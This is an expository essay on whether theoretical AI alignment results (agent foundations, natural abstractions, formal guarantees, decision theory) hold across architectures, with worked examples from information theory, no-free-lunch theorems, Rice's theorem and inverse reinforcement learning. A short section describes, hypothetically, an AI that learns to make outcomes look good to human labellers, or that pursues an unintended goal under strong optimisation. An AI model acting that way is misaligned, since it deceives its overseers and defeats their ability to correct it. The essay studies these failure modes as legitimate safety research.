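# Whether theoretical alignment research holds for any AI architecture

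## The claim and the four research programmes it covers

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, especially systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Most alignment researchers work on today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and nearly all use one network design, the transformer. A much smaller group works with definitions and theorems. Some of them hold that their results do not depend on transformers and so would still be useful if someone built advanced AI another way.

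Alex Altair, an independent researcher, takes the theory of computation as his model. He writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that computation is "substrate-independent", meaning that it is the same whatever it runs on. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety* (2025), a catalogue of the field, describes the aim of agent foundations similarly. Researchers first work out what it means for an agent to be aligned "in a substrate independent way", and only later use that understanding to design safe architectures. One small group in the review also uses the claim to criticise rival approaches. Much current safety work relies on probes, which read a concept off a network's internal activity, and on steering, which alters that activity to change behaviour. Both depend on linear algebra on graphics chips. The group expects neither method to transfer if later AI runs on something else,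 such as neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons. It wants to infer a system's goals from a "telic DAG", a graph that leaves out the substrate.

Altair's own position is more careful than the slogan. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he chooses not to prove theorems about particular transformers for now, partly because far more people already study such systems than study agency. But he lets possible uses in machine learning constrain his work, and he wants results that apply to the real world, through a long chain of approximations if necessary.

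Critics doubt that theoretical results ever apply to real systems. A theorem that assumes no particular mechanism still holds when a new one is invented, but for the same reason an engineer may learn nothing from it about a specific system. A commenter on *PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, wrote that theoretical alignment is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits the language models people actually build. Whether the criticism is right depends on which systems a result covers, whether these include real systems, whether anyone can find the theory's objects inside them, and whether the result matters for safety.

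### What "architecture" can mean

People run at least four things together under this word, and a result can be independent of one while resting heavily on another.

Strictly, the architecture is the design of the computation. A developer changes it by replacing a transformer, in which each position in a text can draw directly on the earlier ones, with a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. (Altair's word "substrate" is wider and takes in the hardware as well.)

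The training method is separate from the network's design. Nearly all current systems learn by gradient descent, in which an algorithm measures the network's error, adjusts every numerical weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. Switching to evolutionary search, which makes random variants of a network and keeps the ones that score best, would be a real change in training method, but it could leave the design the same.

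Then there are the training data, which the system learns from, and the objective, which determines what it gets credit for. A laboratory that trains a transformer to predict the next word of human text, and then rewards it for solving problems with checkable answers, has changed both the data and the objective, but not the network design or gradient descent. Diffusion language models learn to restore damaged text instead of predicting the next word. People often call them a new architecture, though the network is usually still a transformer.

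The last assumption is that the system is an agent at all, something that pursues goals by acting. "Scientist AI", a proposal associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drops this assumption. It would be a powerful model of the world that has no goals, includes uncertainty in its outputs, and can check the actions that riskier agents propose. This description does not require a new kind of network. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* predicts that large general-purpose models will often not fit the description of an agent even without being designed that way, on the grounds that thinking and wanting can exist separately.

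A theorem about every system that steers the world towards a target holds with or without gradient descent, but it does not apply to a Scientist AI that truly lacks goals. The idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts does not require the learners to be agents, but it does require them to observe much the same world, so a change of training data is more likely to undermine it than a change of network. Showing that a result does not depend on the transformer therefore does not show whether it depends on gradient descent, goals or training data.

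### The four programmes

**Agent foundations** is the attempt to understand agency, goals and optimisation mathematically, without reference to a particular kind of AI. Altair starts from optimisation, which he describes as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. He tests candidate definitions on a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and human beings. On his rough account, an agent also has something like a model of the world, a boundary with inputs and outputs, and a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that it roughly maximises. He hopes to settle by proof whether a process that succeeds across a wide range of worlds must build a model of which world it is in. Others in the field include Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda seeks one theory of agents for both humans and AIs, and Abram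 Demski, who studies how a system could modify itself and keep its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did much of the early work. The field is small but active, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index lists conferences at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026.

**Natural abstractions** is the hypothesis that very different learners of the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. A person and an AI that both observe forests should both end up with something like "tree", however differently each stores it. John Wentworth and David Lorrell are the central figures, and Arb Research also lists Sam Eisenstat and Fernando Rosas. They study when one mind's concepts can be faithfully translated into another's. The hope is that a developer could use such a translation to find the component of an AI that represents its goal and replace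 it with a goal expressed in the AI's own concepts. This requires the AI to have a separable goal component, which the convergence of concepts would not by itself establish.

**Formal guarantees** are proofs, from stated assumptions, that a system's behaviour meets a specification. Arb Research describes two different projects. In guaranteed-safe AI, the proof concerns the system's outputs, regardless of how the system was made. A "gatekeeper" between a possibly dangerous AI and the world allows an action only with a proof that, according to a mathematical model of the world, the action satisfies a safety specification. David "davidad" Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell all work in this area. The question is whether such a check can work without anyone understanding the AI that proposed the action. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees study the training process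 instead. They aim to show that with enough good human data, training time and network capacity, the system meets its specification in the limit. Resolution, a new nonprofit that pursues this work, concedes that such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that learn from reward) but not for any class of learner powerful enough to plausibly reach general intelligence. It intends to assume certain things about training and prove the rest.

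**Decision theory** is the study of which choices are rational, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Altair counts it among the core topics of agent foundations but leaves it to others because MIRI has covered it comparatively well. This report treats it separately because a theory of rational choice, unlike a theory of what agents are, can be correct even if no existing system fits it. A typical question is how an agent should act when someone can predict its choice, or when an exact copy of it faces the same decision. For humans these cases are mostly thought experiments, but anyone who has a program's files can copy the program. MIRI's answer is functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as though it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, among others, study the related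 problem of how several AI agents will interact.

### Prosaic alignment

All of this is usually contrasted with prosaic alignment, research that assumes developers will build advanced AI by methods much like today's. The term comes from Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In a 2016 passage reproduced in the comments on *PSA*, he described a "prosaic" artificial general intelligence as one that reproduces human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network, combined with simple devices such as memory and attention and trained by some variant of reinforcement learning, would be enough. He concluded that this case should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

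Alignment work is prosaic because of what it assumes about how AI will be built, and it can still be theoretical. ARC, for example, does theory, much of it mathematics about how to explain and predict what a neural network will do, and it means to apply the results to language models. Most prosaic work is empirical, though, and the bulk of it is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, which adjusts existing models by optimising their output. The reviewers say this work also rests on assumptions, including that language models might scale to general intelligence and that they learn a roughly human set of concepts.

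### How many people do this work

Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", and it gives far smaller figures for theory. The table groups the relevant entries of the 2025 review under the four programmes.

| Programme | Entry in the review | Full-time equivalents | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Agent foundations (general) | no estimate | 10 |
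| Agent foundations | Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | Tiling agents (self-modification) | 1–10 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | High-actuation spaces (the telic DAG) | 1–10 | 7 |
| Natural abstractions | Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Formal guarantees | Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Formal guarantees | Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 4 |
| Decision theory | no entry of its own | – | – |

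The entries with a figure add up to between 21 and 143, and most of that range comes from guaranteed-safe AI. I trust these numbers only for their order of magnitude, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, specialize in almost none of them, and used only public information.

Money and people have moved towards theory since then. Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Its founders say no large alignment organisation had focused on theory before. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and $100–150 million in initial funding. ARC also expects to grow now that Christiano has returned to lead it, as he explains in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Most of this growth, however, is in theory about neural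 networks and their training. In its plans, Resolution lists agent foundations as one of many areas it finds exciting.

Nguyen and Barnett reach a similar conclusion by listing who does the work. They first titled their post of 12 June 2026 *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment*. They later called that title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment", meaning the alignment of AI far beyond human ability. Their list consists of ARC, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind (its agent foundations work and some of its work on debate between AIs), some scattered academics and independents, and a line of question marks. They do not say that the shortage is a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

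Readers immediately disputed the list. Some asked about names it left out, including MIRI. One questioned why ARC's speculative work on understanding networks counted when work that builds on current interpretability methods did not. Another objected to including debate because they thought it would not scale indefinitely either. The most substantial reply in the comments on *PSA* estimated that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work. That figure includes people working on interpretability, red teaming and the supervision of current models, so the four programmes can account for only a modest part of it.

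## What a result must satisfy to be architecture-independent

Most theoretical results in alignment have the form "every system that meets certain assumptions has a certain property." Such a result is architecture-independent if it is true and usable for every system in a stated class, no matter how developers build those systems. This definition contains four requirements.

A result's scope is the class of systems it covers. Its assumptions determine that class, so a theorem about "all learners" covers fewer systems than its wording suggests if it requires each learner to store explicit probabilities. Applicability is whether real or foreseeable systems meet the assumptions, at least approximately. Identification is a procedure for finding the things the theory refers to, such as goals or beliefs, in a given system. Content is what the result rules out or lets someone do that matters for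 safety. The statement "Every AI is a physical object" holds for all architectures but has no such content.

These requirements are a way of analysing the present question, not an agreed standard in the field, though their ingredients are not new. The most important ingredient comes from John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). Wentworth starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. In his example, Soviet planners reward a factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones, then reward it for weight and get lumps of steel. He calls a definition the "True Name" of a concept if it still holds up under this kind of optimisation. His test is to prove, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems satisfying the definition have the other properties people expect of the concept.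 The mathematical part of the test concerns content, and the empirical part concerns applicability.

The scheme should list identification separately, because a correct definition may not provide a way to find what it defines. Halting is well defined, for example, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given program halts. Wentworth hopes that good definitions of goals and optimisers would let people inspect a trained system for them, but this may also require a method for finding them.

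### One method for every architecture, or a method for each

The claim that a single alignment method works for every architecture (∃m ∀a) implies that every architecture has some method that works for it (∀a ∃m), but the reverse does not hold. Researchers who had a single universal method could apply it to an architecture invented next year, while researchers who knew only that some method exists for each architecture would have to wait for the new one and then find a method for it.

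Only the first claim implies that research done in advance would still apply after a change of architecture. Suppose that, given five years with any kind of network, researchers could always learn to read its goals. The second claim would then be true, but a laboratory that switched designs would have to wait another five years or deploy a system whose goals nobody could read. The earlier work might still have helped by training good researchers and showing that the problem has a solution, but the method would be obsolete.

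An alignment method could fall between architecture-independent and architecture-specific if it took a description of the architecture as an input. It would still be one method after a change of architecture, and only the description would need replacing. How much work that saves depends on how hard the description is to write. Some learning algorithms are general in a similar way. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) distinguishes algorithms that take only data from those that also take a model, meaning a set of hypotheses the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks from that set the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The procedure is the same in every application, although the user chooses a new set each time.

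### A result that passes

Wentworth's example of a True Name comes from information theory. An engineer is designing secure electronic equipment that leaks a faint radio signal. An adversary using more elaborate statistics may still extract information from a leak that has zero correlation with the signals inside, but no adversary can extract any from a leak that has zero mutual information with them.

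For example, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is Y = X².

| Internal signal X | Leak Y | Probability | X times Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

X and XY both average zero, so X and Y have zero covariance and zero correlation. Anyone who fits a straight line to the data will find no relationship. Yet the leak always reveals whether X is zero. An adversary guessing X is right one time in three without the leak and two times in three with it.

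Mutual information, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about one variable that knowledge of the other removes. Here the uncertainty about Y is

H(Y) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Knowing X removes all uncertainty about Y, so the mutual information is 0.918 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so Y also carries 0.918 bits about X.

Zero mutual information between X and Y means that they are statistically independent, so the probabilities of the values of X are the same whatever value Y takes. Anything an adversary computes from Y, even using random numbers of its own, is then also independent of X, and its guesses about X are no better than guesses made without the leak. This holds whether the adversary is a person, a transformer or a machine that nobody has invented yet, and however long it computes.

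This result does well on all four requirements. Its scope is every possible reader of the signal. Identification is easy because the engineer knows which signals to compare, and the content is exactly what the engineer wanted. Applicability takes more care, because the proof assumes the reader has only Y. Suppose a secret key is one random bit, the equipment's power use is another, and the radio leak is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The leak alone has zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who also watches the power meter can work out the key. The engineer therefore has to apply the condition jointly to everything the adversary can observe.

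The theorem holds whatever the reader's architecture because it constrains what goes into the reader and does not describe the reader itself. This approach suits a problem about keeping secrets, but much of alignment concerns what a system wants or will do, and a theorem about that has to describe the system somehow.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show precisely what happens when a theorem about learning or search covers every system and every task.

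The version for search concerns functions that give each point in a finite set one of finitely many values. It applies to algorithms that learn about the function only by testing points and never test a point twice. For a given number of tests, measure of performance and score, any two such algorithms reach that score on exactly the same number of possible functions. When the goal is to find high values, a method that climbs towards them therefore does no better, over all possible functions, than one that heads downhill.

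Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the version for learning with an algorithm that predicts each morning for three days, based on the previous days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two on another three, and three on the last. Averaged across the histories, every algorithm therefore has an error of one half, even the algorithms that no one would call learning. The example also shows the quantifier distinction, since each history has 16 algorithms that predict it perfectly, but no algorithm predicts more than one history perfectly.

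Averaging over all tasks with equal weight amounts to assuming a world where every continuation is equally likely. In such a world, past experience carries no information about the future, so all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert never justified treating this world as the default. They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging: for every algorithm that takes only data, there is a task on which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, a learner that sees no more than half of the possible cases has an expected error of at least a quarter on some task, although another learner makes no errors on the same task.

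Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, takes the theorems' main lesson to be a formula for an algorithm's expected performance: the sum over all problems f of P(f), the probability of meeting f, times the algorithm's performance on f. Expected performance therefore depends on how well the algorithm matches the world, which P(f) describes. Wolpert denies that the theorems recommend giving all problems equal weight.

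The theorems rule out a performance guarantee that assumes nothing about the task. They do not rule out guarantees for a restricted set of tasks, and nearly every restriction is enough to escape the exact result. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) explains that, when every function in a set has equal weight, all search algorithms tie only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which point has which value never produces a function outside the set. By the paper's formula, for functions that assign 0 or 1 to eight points, only 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets qualify. Realistic sets tend not to qualify. If neighbouring points must have fairly similar values, for instance, some shuffles will put a very high value next to a very low one, which produces a function outside the set. Igel and Toussaint call escaping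 the tie a "Free Appetizer", because it does not show which algorithm is better.

Researchers still disagree about how much the structure of real problems helps. Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems share a structure that short programs can describe, and that neural networks favour such structure. Wolpert replied to earlier arguments of this kind that they assume a particular P(f), which is consistent with his theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that shared structure helps but asks "low complexity relative to what, and why", since an argument from past success already relies on induction. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that no notion of "general learning" is independent of the distribution of tasks.

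A theorem can leave the learner's design completely open as long as it assumes something about the world the learner faces. The natural abstractions programme does this by stating conditions on the world under which variables called natural latents exist. A theorist who makes no assumptions about either the learner or its environment cannot prove that anything is learned well.

### Rice's theorem

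The corresponding limit on checking programs comes from computability theory. A program's behaviour is the function from its inputs to its outputs, which may be undefined for inputs on which the program runs forever. Rice's theorem, as stated in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), is that a property of such behaviour is decidable if and only if it is trivial. A property is decidable if one algorithm, given any program, always stops and correctly answers whether the program has the property. It is trivial if every program has it or none does.

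The proof is short for a property such as "never produces a forbidden output". Given any program M and any input, we can build a new program that runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then produces a forbidden output. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts. A perfect safety checker would therefore determine whether M halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M.

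The theorem rules out any single checker that is always right about every program. Fox stresses that it does not stop anyone from settling the question for a particular program. For each program, one of two trivial algorithms gives the right answer: the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no". Properties of a program's construction, such as how many internal states it has, also fall outside the theorem, and many are easy to check.

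Developers can also choose which programs to write. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to alignment but stresses that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs ("the keyword here is arbitrary"). A developer who starts from components with a proven property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it, can build an unlimited number of systems that have it. The paper also points out that an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, so whether the network has the property is decidable. Brute force is hopeless in practice, because even a 300-bit input, which is less than forty characters of plain text, gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

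Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as persistently safe. He argues against Melo and colleagues using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He applies Rice's theorem again for systems that rewrite themselves, this time to the property of staying safe after the next change. Both arguments are about a verifier that must handle every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check one fixed finite system at one moment, though this may be infeasible in practice. A developer could also build a system that makes only those changes that come with a proof of safety. He counts this as giving up generality, and it does exclude some changes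 that would have been safe. But Rice's theorem does not show that such a system would be too narrow to be useful or to count as general in the ordinary sense.

### Whether impossibility results transfer more easily

Impossibility theorems seem the most likely results to still hold when architectures change. If researchers prove that no method works for every system in some class, the proof still holds after someone adds a new kind of system to that class, because enlarging the class cannot make the task easier. But a method that worked for every system in the original class may fail on the new kind.

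The advantage reverses when the question is about one particular system. A method that works for the whole class also works for that system, but the impossibility theorem gives no information about it. Developers always work on a particular system, so an impossibility theorem of this form has rather little content for them, although it is durable.

Some impossibility results do apply to each system separately. Turing's, for example, implies that no machine can correctly decide whether every program halts. Fox argues that this limit binds intelligent machines of any physical construction, including quantum computers, because a Turing machine can simulate all the physics we know of, if sometimes very slowly. A developer can therefore discard any safety plan that relies on a superintelligent checker being right about every program. The mutual-information result has the same form, since it says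 that extraction fails for every reader. How well a result transfers depends more on this form than on whether the result is positive or negative.

Papers that apply impossibility results to AI are not always careful about what those results rule out. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. If a machine can run any program, there are indeed questions about its behavior that no algorithm can answer for every input. But if the machine can print only digits, we can still predict that it will never print a letter. General undecidability does not establish whether any of the unpredictable behavior is dangerous. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) describes its theorems on extracting protected information through prompts as independent of architecture and applicable to future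 superintelligence. The order of the quantifiers matters for a claim that broad, because a proof that no single safeguard protects every system would still allow a safeguard that protects a particular system.

### When the assumptions hold only approximately

No real device meets a mathematical assumption exactly. An engineer cannot show by measurement that a radio leak carries zero information, and any physical shield lets a little through. A theorem is useful for real systems only if a small violation of its assumptions causes only a small error in its conclusion. Some true theorems lack this property, so it has to be proved separately.

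The mutual-information result has it. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012), in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, study an eavesdropper who receives a noisy copy of an encrypted message. Let L be the mutual information, in bits, between the message and what the eavesdropper receives, taking the worst case over all the ways of choosing messages. Now let the eavesdropper name any two messages, flip a fair coin to decide which to send, and ask which one it was. The eavesdropper's advantage is twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one, so that pure guessing scores zero. Bellare and colleagues prove that

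advantage ≤ √(2L),

even for an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. If L is 0.0002 bits, the advantage is at most 0.02, and the eavesdropper is right at most 51% of the time. The square root makes improvement expensive, as cutting the advantage tenfold through this bound takes a leak a hundred times smaller. But the error does shrink to zero with the leak. *Semantically Secure Lattice Codes for the Gaussian Wiretap Channel* (2012) extends the link between small mutual information and security to continuous channels, the kind that describes a radio signal.

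Earlier work had measured the leak only for messages chosen uniformly at random. Bellare and colleagues construct a scheme that is secure by that measure but insecure by their worst-case measure. Real messages are often far from random (a vote may have only two possible values), so a leak that is tiny on average can still reveal the messages people actually send. Similarly, an AI system that nearly meets an assumption on typical inputs may be far from meeting it on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

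Inverse reinforcement learning is a case where approximation fails. The method is meant to infer what someone wants, in the form of a reward function, from what they do. It needs a model of how wants lead to actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person sometimes picks worse options, but the worse an option is, the less likely they are to pick it. If people behaved exactly like this, the method would recover from their complete behaviour a reward function that ranks all courses of action in the right order.

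People do not behave exactly like this. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which departures the method tolerates. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred and true rewards rank everything identically, and conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward.

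Suppose, for example, that a person prefers tea and the model predicts they will choose it 50.1% of the time, but because of a small habit the model leaves out, they choose it 49.9% of the time. The method then infers that they prefer coffee. A change of 0.2 percentage points in behaviour has produced an error of 1, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale. The mistake is harmless if the person hardly cares which drink they get. But someone who chooses very erratically will choose each drink about equally often even when a great deal is at stake, and an AI that optimised the inferred reward would then serve them coffee every time.

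A better model of behaviour would help, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how closely the model must match actual behaviour for the inferences to be accurate. Learning the model from the same data is unreliable. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that only prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model cannot identify both from one data set. A related problem is that almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

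Inverse reinforcement learning infers a system's goals only from its behaviour, so it does not depend on whether the system is a transformer or something else. However, it cannot reliably identify those goals. Evidence from inside the system could help narrow down the candidates, but researchers would need to know something about how the system works to interpret it.

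## The case that a theory of agency holds for any system

Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so people have to look inside an AI as well to learn its goals, and they have to know what to look for. Researchers in agent foundations want a theory of goals, beliefs and agents that they could use to work this out for any system. They argue that any looser specification of what people want fails under strong optimisation, that people understood computation before they built computers, and that aligned AIs may build successors of a different kind.

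### Definitions that survive optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth considers a simple plan in which people label actions and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue whatever gets good labels. He expects this to fail in two ways. First, people will sometimes label bad things as good, so the AI will learn to make things look good. He compares the result to food arranged for Instagram, which looks beautiful in photos but tastes mediocre. Second, even with perfect labels, the AI may learn some other goal that happened to lead to good labels during training. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans use condoms. Neither problem looks serious until the AI optimises hard.

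Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Any alignment method relies on a stand-in for what people want, such as a label, a reward or a goal the AI has learned.
2. Strong optimisation pushes a system into unfamiliar situations, where a stand-in that merely went along with the real target stops tracking it.
3. Advanced AI will optimise very strongly.
4. Alignment therefore needs True Names, definitions that keep working under optimisation.

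A True Name for human values, or for something that reliably points to them, would deal with the faulty labels. True Names for "optimiser" and "goal" would help researchers find the unintended goals. These definitions depend on others. A goal concerns things in the agent's model of the world, so defining goals requires defining world models. People want a tree to be healthy but have no preference about its atoms, so a definition of world models needs an account of abstraction. Wentworth's list of concepts to define also includes counterfactuals and embeddedness, the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. He thinks researchers reach much the same list wherever they start.

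In the first version of *The Plan*, an outline of his research priorities, Wentworth imagines researchers who want to predict how far a trained network will divide into separate modules. They could train many networks, measure each one and fit a curve. He expects the curve to work until an engineer builds a new architecture unlike the networks they measured. If the researchers had instead proved that certain conditions produce modules, they could check whether the new architecture meets those conditions. *The Plan* (2023) adds that problems that block many different approaches to alignment are worth working on because they are more likely to block the approaches nobody has thought of yet.

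A True Name does not have to be exact. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is and V(x) the stand-in, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If x* is the outcome with the highest V, then for every other outcome y

U(x*) ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If the measure an AI optimises is always within ε of the true value, the AI's choice is within 2ε of the best available, however hard it optimises. Wentworth uses this result to explain the Soviet nail factory, where the number of nails stopped being even a rough measure of usefulness once the nails became tiny. But the ε bound has to hold for every outcome the AI could bring about, including ones nobody has seen, so developers cannot establish it by testing a sample.

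The weakest step in the argument is from "alignment needs something robust" to "alignment needs a mathematical theory". Wentworth himself observes that competition and reputation solved the nail problem long before anyone had a formal theory of markets, and that people could see that one-time pads (ciphers using each random key only once) were secure before anyone proved it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often disastrously, because they could not tell which parts mattered. In 2020 he put the chance that developers would succeed by training AI in the obvious ways and fixing problems as they appeared at roughly 10%. Someone who puts it at 60% has much less reason to wait for a theory.

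### Learning from bacteria and markets

Wentworth wants one theory to cover bacteria, markets, people and trained networks. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he describes the ideal agent as a limiting case. Humans come closer to it than bacteria do, and both come much closer than a rock. Theorists can therefore check their mathematics against agents that already exist and correct it.

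Wentworth gives financial markets as an example. According to results called coherence theorems, a trader must act as though it maximises expected utility if nobody can drain it of money through a series of trades. An ideal market meets this condition, so Wentworth looked for its utility function. He found an existing proof that such a market need not have one.

A market's prices depend on how wealth is divided among its traders. Suppose a market holds 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. One trader always keeps two-thirds of their wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the opposite. If they are equally rich, half the money is in each stock, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the first trader has four-fifths of the wealth, 60% of the money is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for one and a half Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same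 in both cases, but its preferences differ because of the trades that led there. The coherence theorems tacitly assume that an agent's preferences don't depend on its past trades in this way. Wentworth concludes that theorists need to revise their idea of an ideal agent.

Wentworth's work on the bacterium *E. coli* went less well. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe it as gathering information and pursuing food, but their equations contain only chemical quantities. Wentworth searched a set of these equations for a simple probabilistic model of the bacterium's surroundings. He failed to identify one, although *E. coli* is far simpler than a language model. As he reports in *The Plan* (2023), the search was extremely unstable numerically because his definition left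 the answer badly underdetermined. He thinks the definition omitted constraints that people rely on without noticing when they recognise an agent.

### The precedent of computation

Needing a theory does not make one possible. Altair's *Agent foundations* supplies an argument that it is possible, and that researchers can find it in advance:

1. Computation does not depend on what a computer is made of, so people could work out much of its theory without building one.
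2. Agency does not depend on what an agent is made of either.
3. People already have enough experience of agents to form the right concepts.
4. Researchers can therefore work out a theory of agency before powerful artificial agents exist.

Altair thinks that reasoning alone is sometimes not enough. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered computability theory, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested a computing machine. But he thinks the contemporaries of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, could have discovered it without knowing about transistors. Quantum computing is a more recent example of theory preceding implementation. Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for factoring numbers in 1994, and nobody ran it until 2001, when researchers used it to factor 15.

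Altair's history of Turing is less certain. He writes that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter who remembered Andrew Hodges's biography replied that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The title of Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supports the commenter. The Entscheidungsproblem, which David Hilbert had posed, is to find a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given statement of first-order logic is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing had to define "mechanical procedure". He analysed a person calculating on paper, who can take in only a few symbols at once, has finitely many states of mind and changes the page one small step at a time.

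This correction partly supports Altair's case. Turing based his definition on logic and human clerks, yet it also covered electronic machines that nobody had built. However, Turing had a precise question that he could answer only with the right definition. He also had independent confirmation, because Alonzo Church had arrived at a definition that looked very different, and Turing proved that both define the same functions. Agent foundations has no comparable question and no such agreement between definitions. Altair admits that the field is "not totally sure which substrate independent thing it is" studying. Commenters also suspect that computation is unusually easy to formalise.

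Even a completely successful theory of agency might leave most of the work to engineers. Similarly, computability theory establishes what a machine can compute, but programmers still have to find the bugs in their programs.

### Why microscopic detail drops out in physics

Physics has a precedent in which scientists know why very different materials obey the same law. In a sealed container of liquid and vapour, the two densities converge as the temperature T rises and become equal at a critical temperature T_c. Just below T_c, the difference in density is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where β is about 0.326. The exponent is the same for carbon dioxide, xenon, and magnets with a single preferred axis, whose magnetisation vanishes in the same way. Bringing any of these systems ten times closer to its critical temperature shrinks the density difference or magnetisation by a factor of about 2.1.

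Kenneth Wilson explained this agreement in the early 1970s with a method called the renormalisation group. Near the critical point, a fluid contains patches of higher and lower density at every size, up to sizes far larger than a molecule. A physicist can average over small blocks of the material, treat each block as a single unit, work out how the blocks affect one another, and repeat with larger blocks. Each time the block size doubles, the effective distance from the critical temperature roughly triples, while the slowest-shrinking correction from microscopic details falls to about 0.56 of its previous size. After ten doublings, this correction is about 1/300 of its original size.

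For materials with short-range forces, the critical exponent depends only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. The exponent is about 0.37 for a three-dimensional magnet whose magnetization can point in any direction, and exactly 1/8 for a two-dimensional magnet whose magnetization is restricted to one axis. The critical temperature, however, depends on the molecules, and is about 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 17 °C for xenon. Far from the critical point, much more of the behaviour depends on the molecules.

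A theory of agency would need an equivalent of this averaging, a process that removes the details of how an agent is built and leaves its goals and beliefs. Wentworth proposes selection. In the first version of *The Plan*, he suggests that both evolution and gradient descent favour solutions that still work after small changes to the system or its surroundings. He hopes to prove that such solutions tend to be modular and goal-directed, whatever they are made of. The arguments for this were informal when he wrote.

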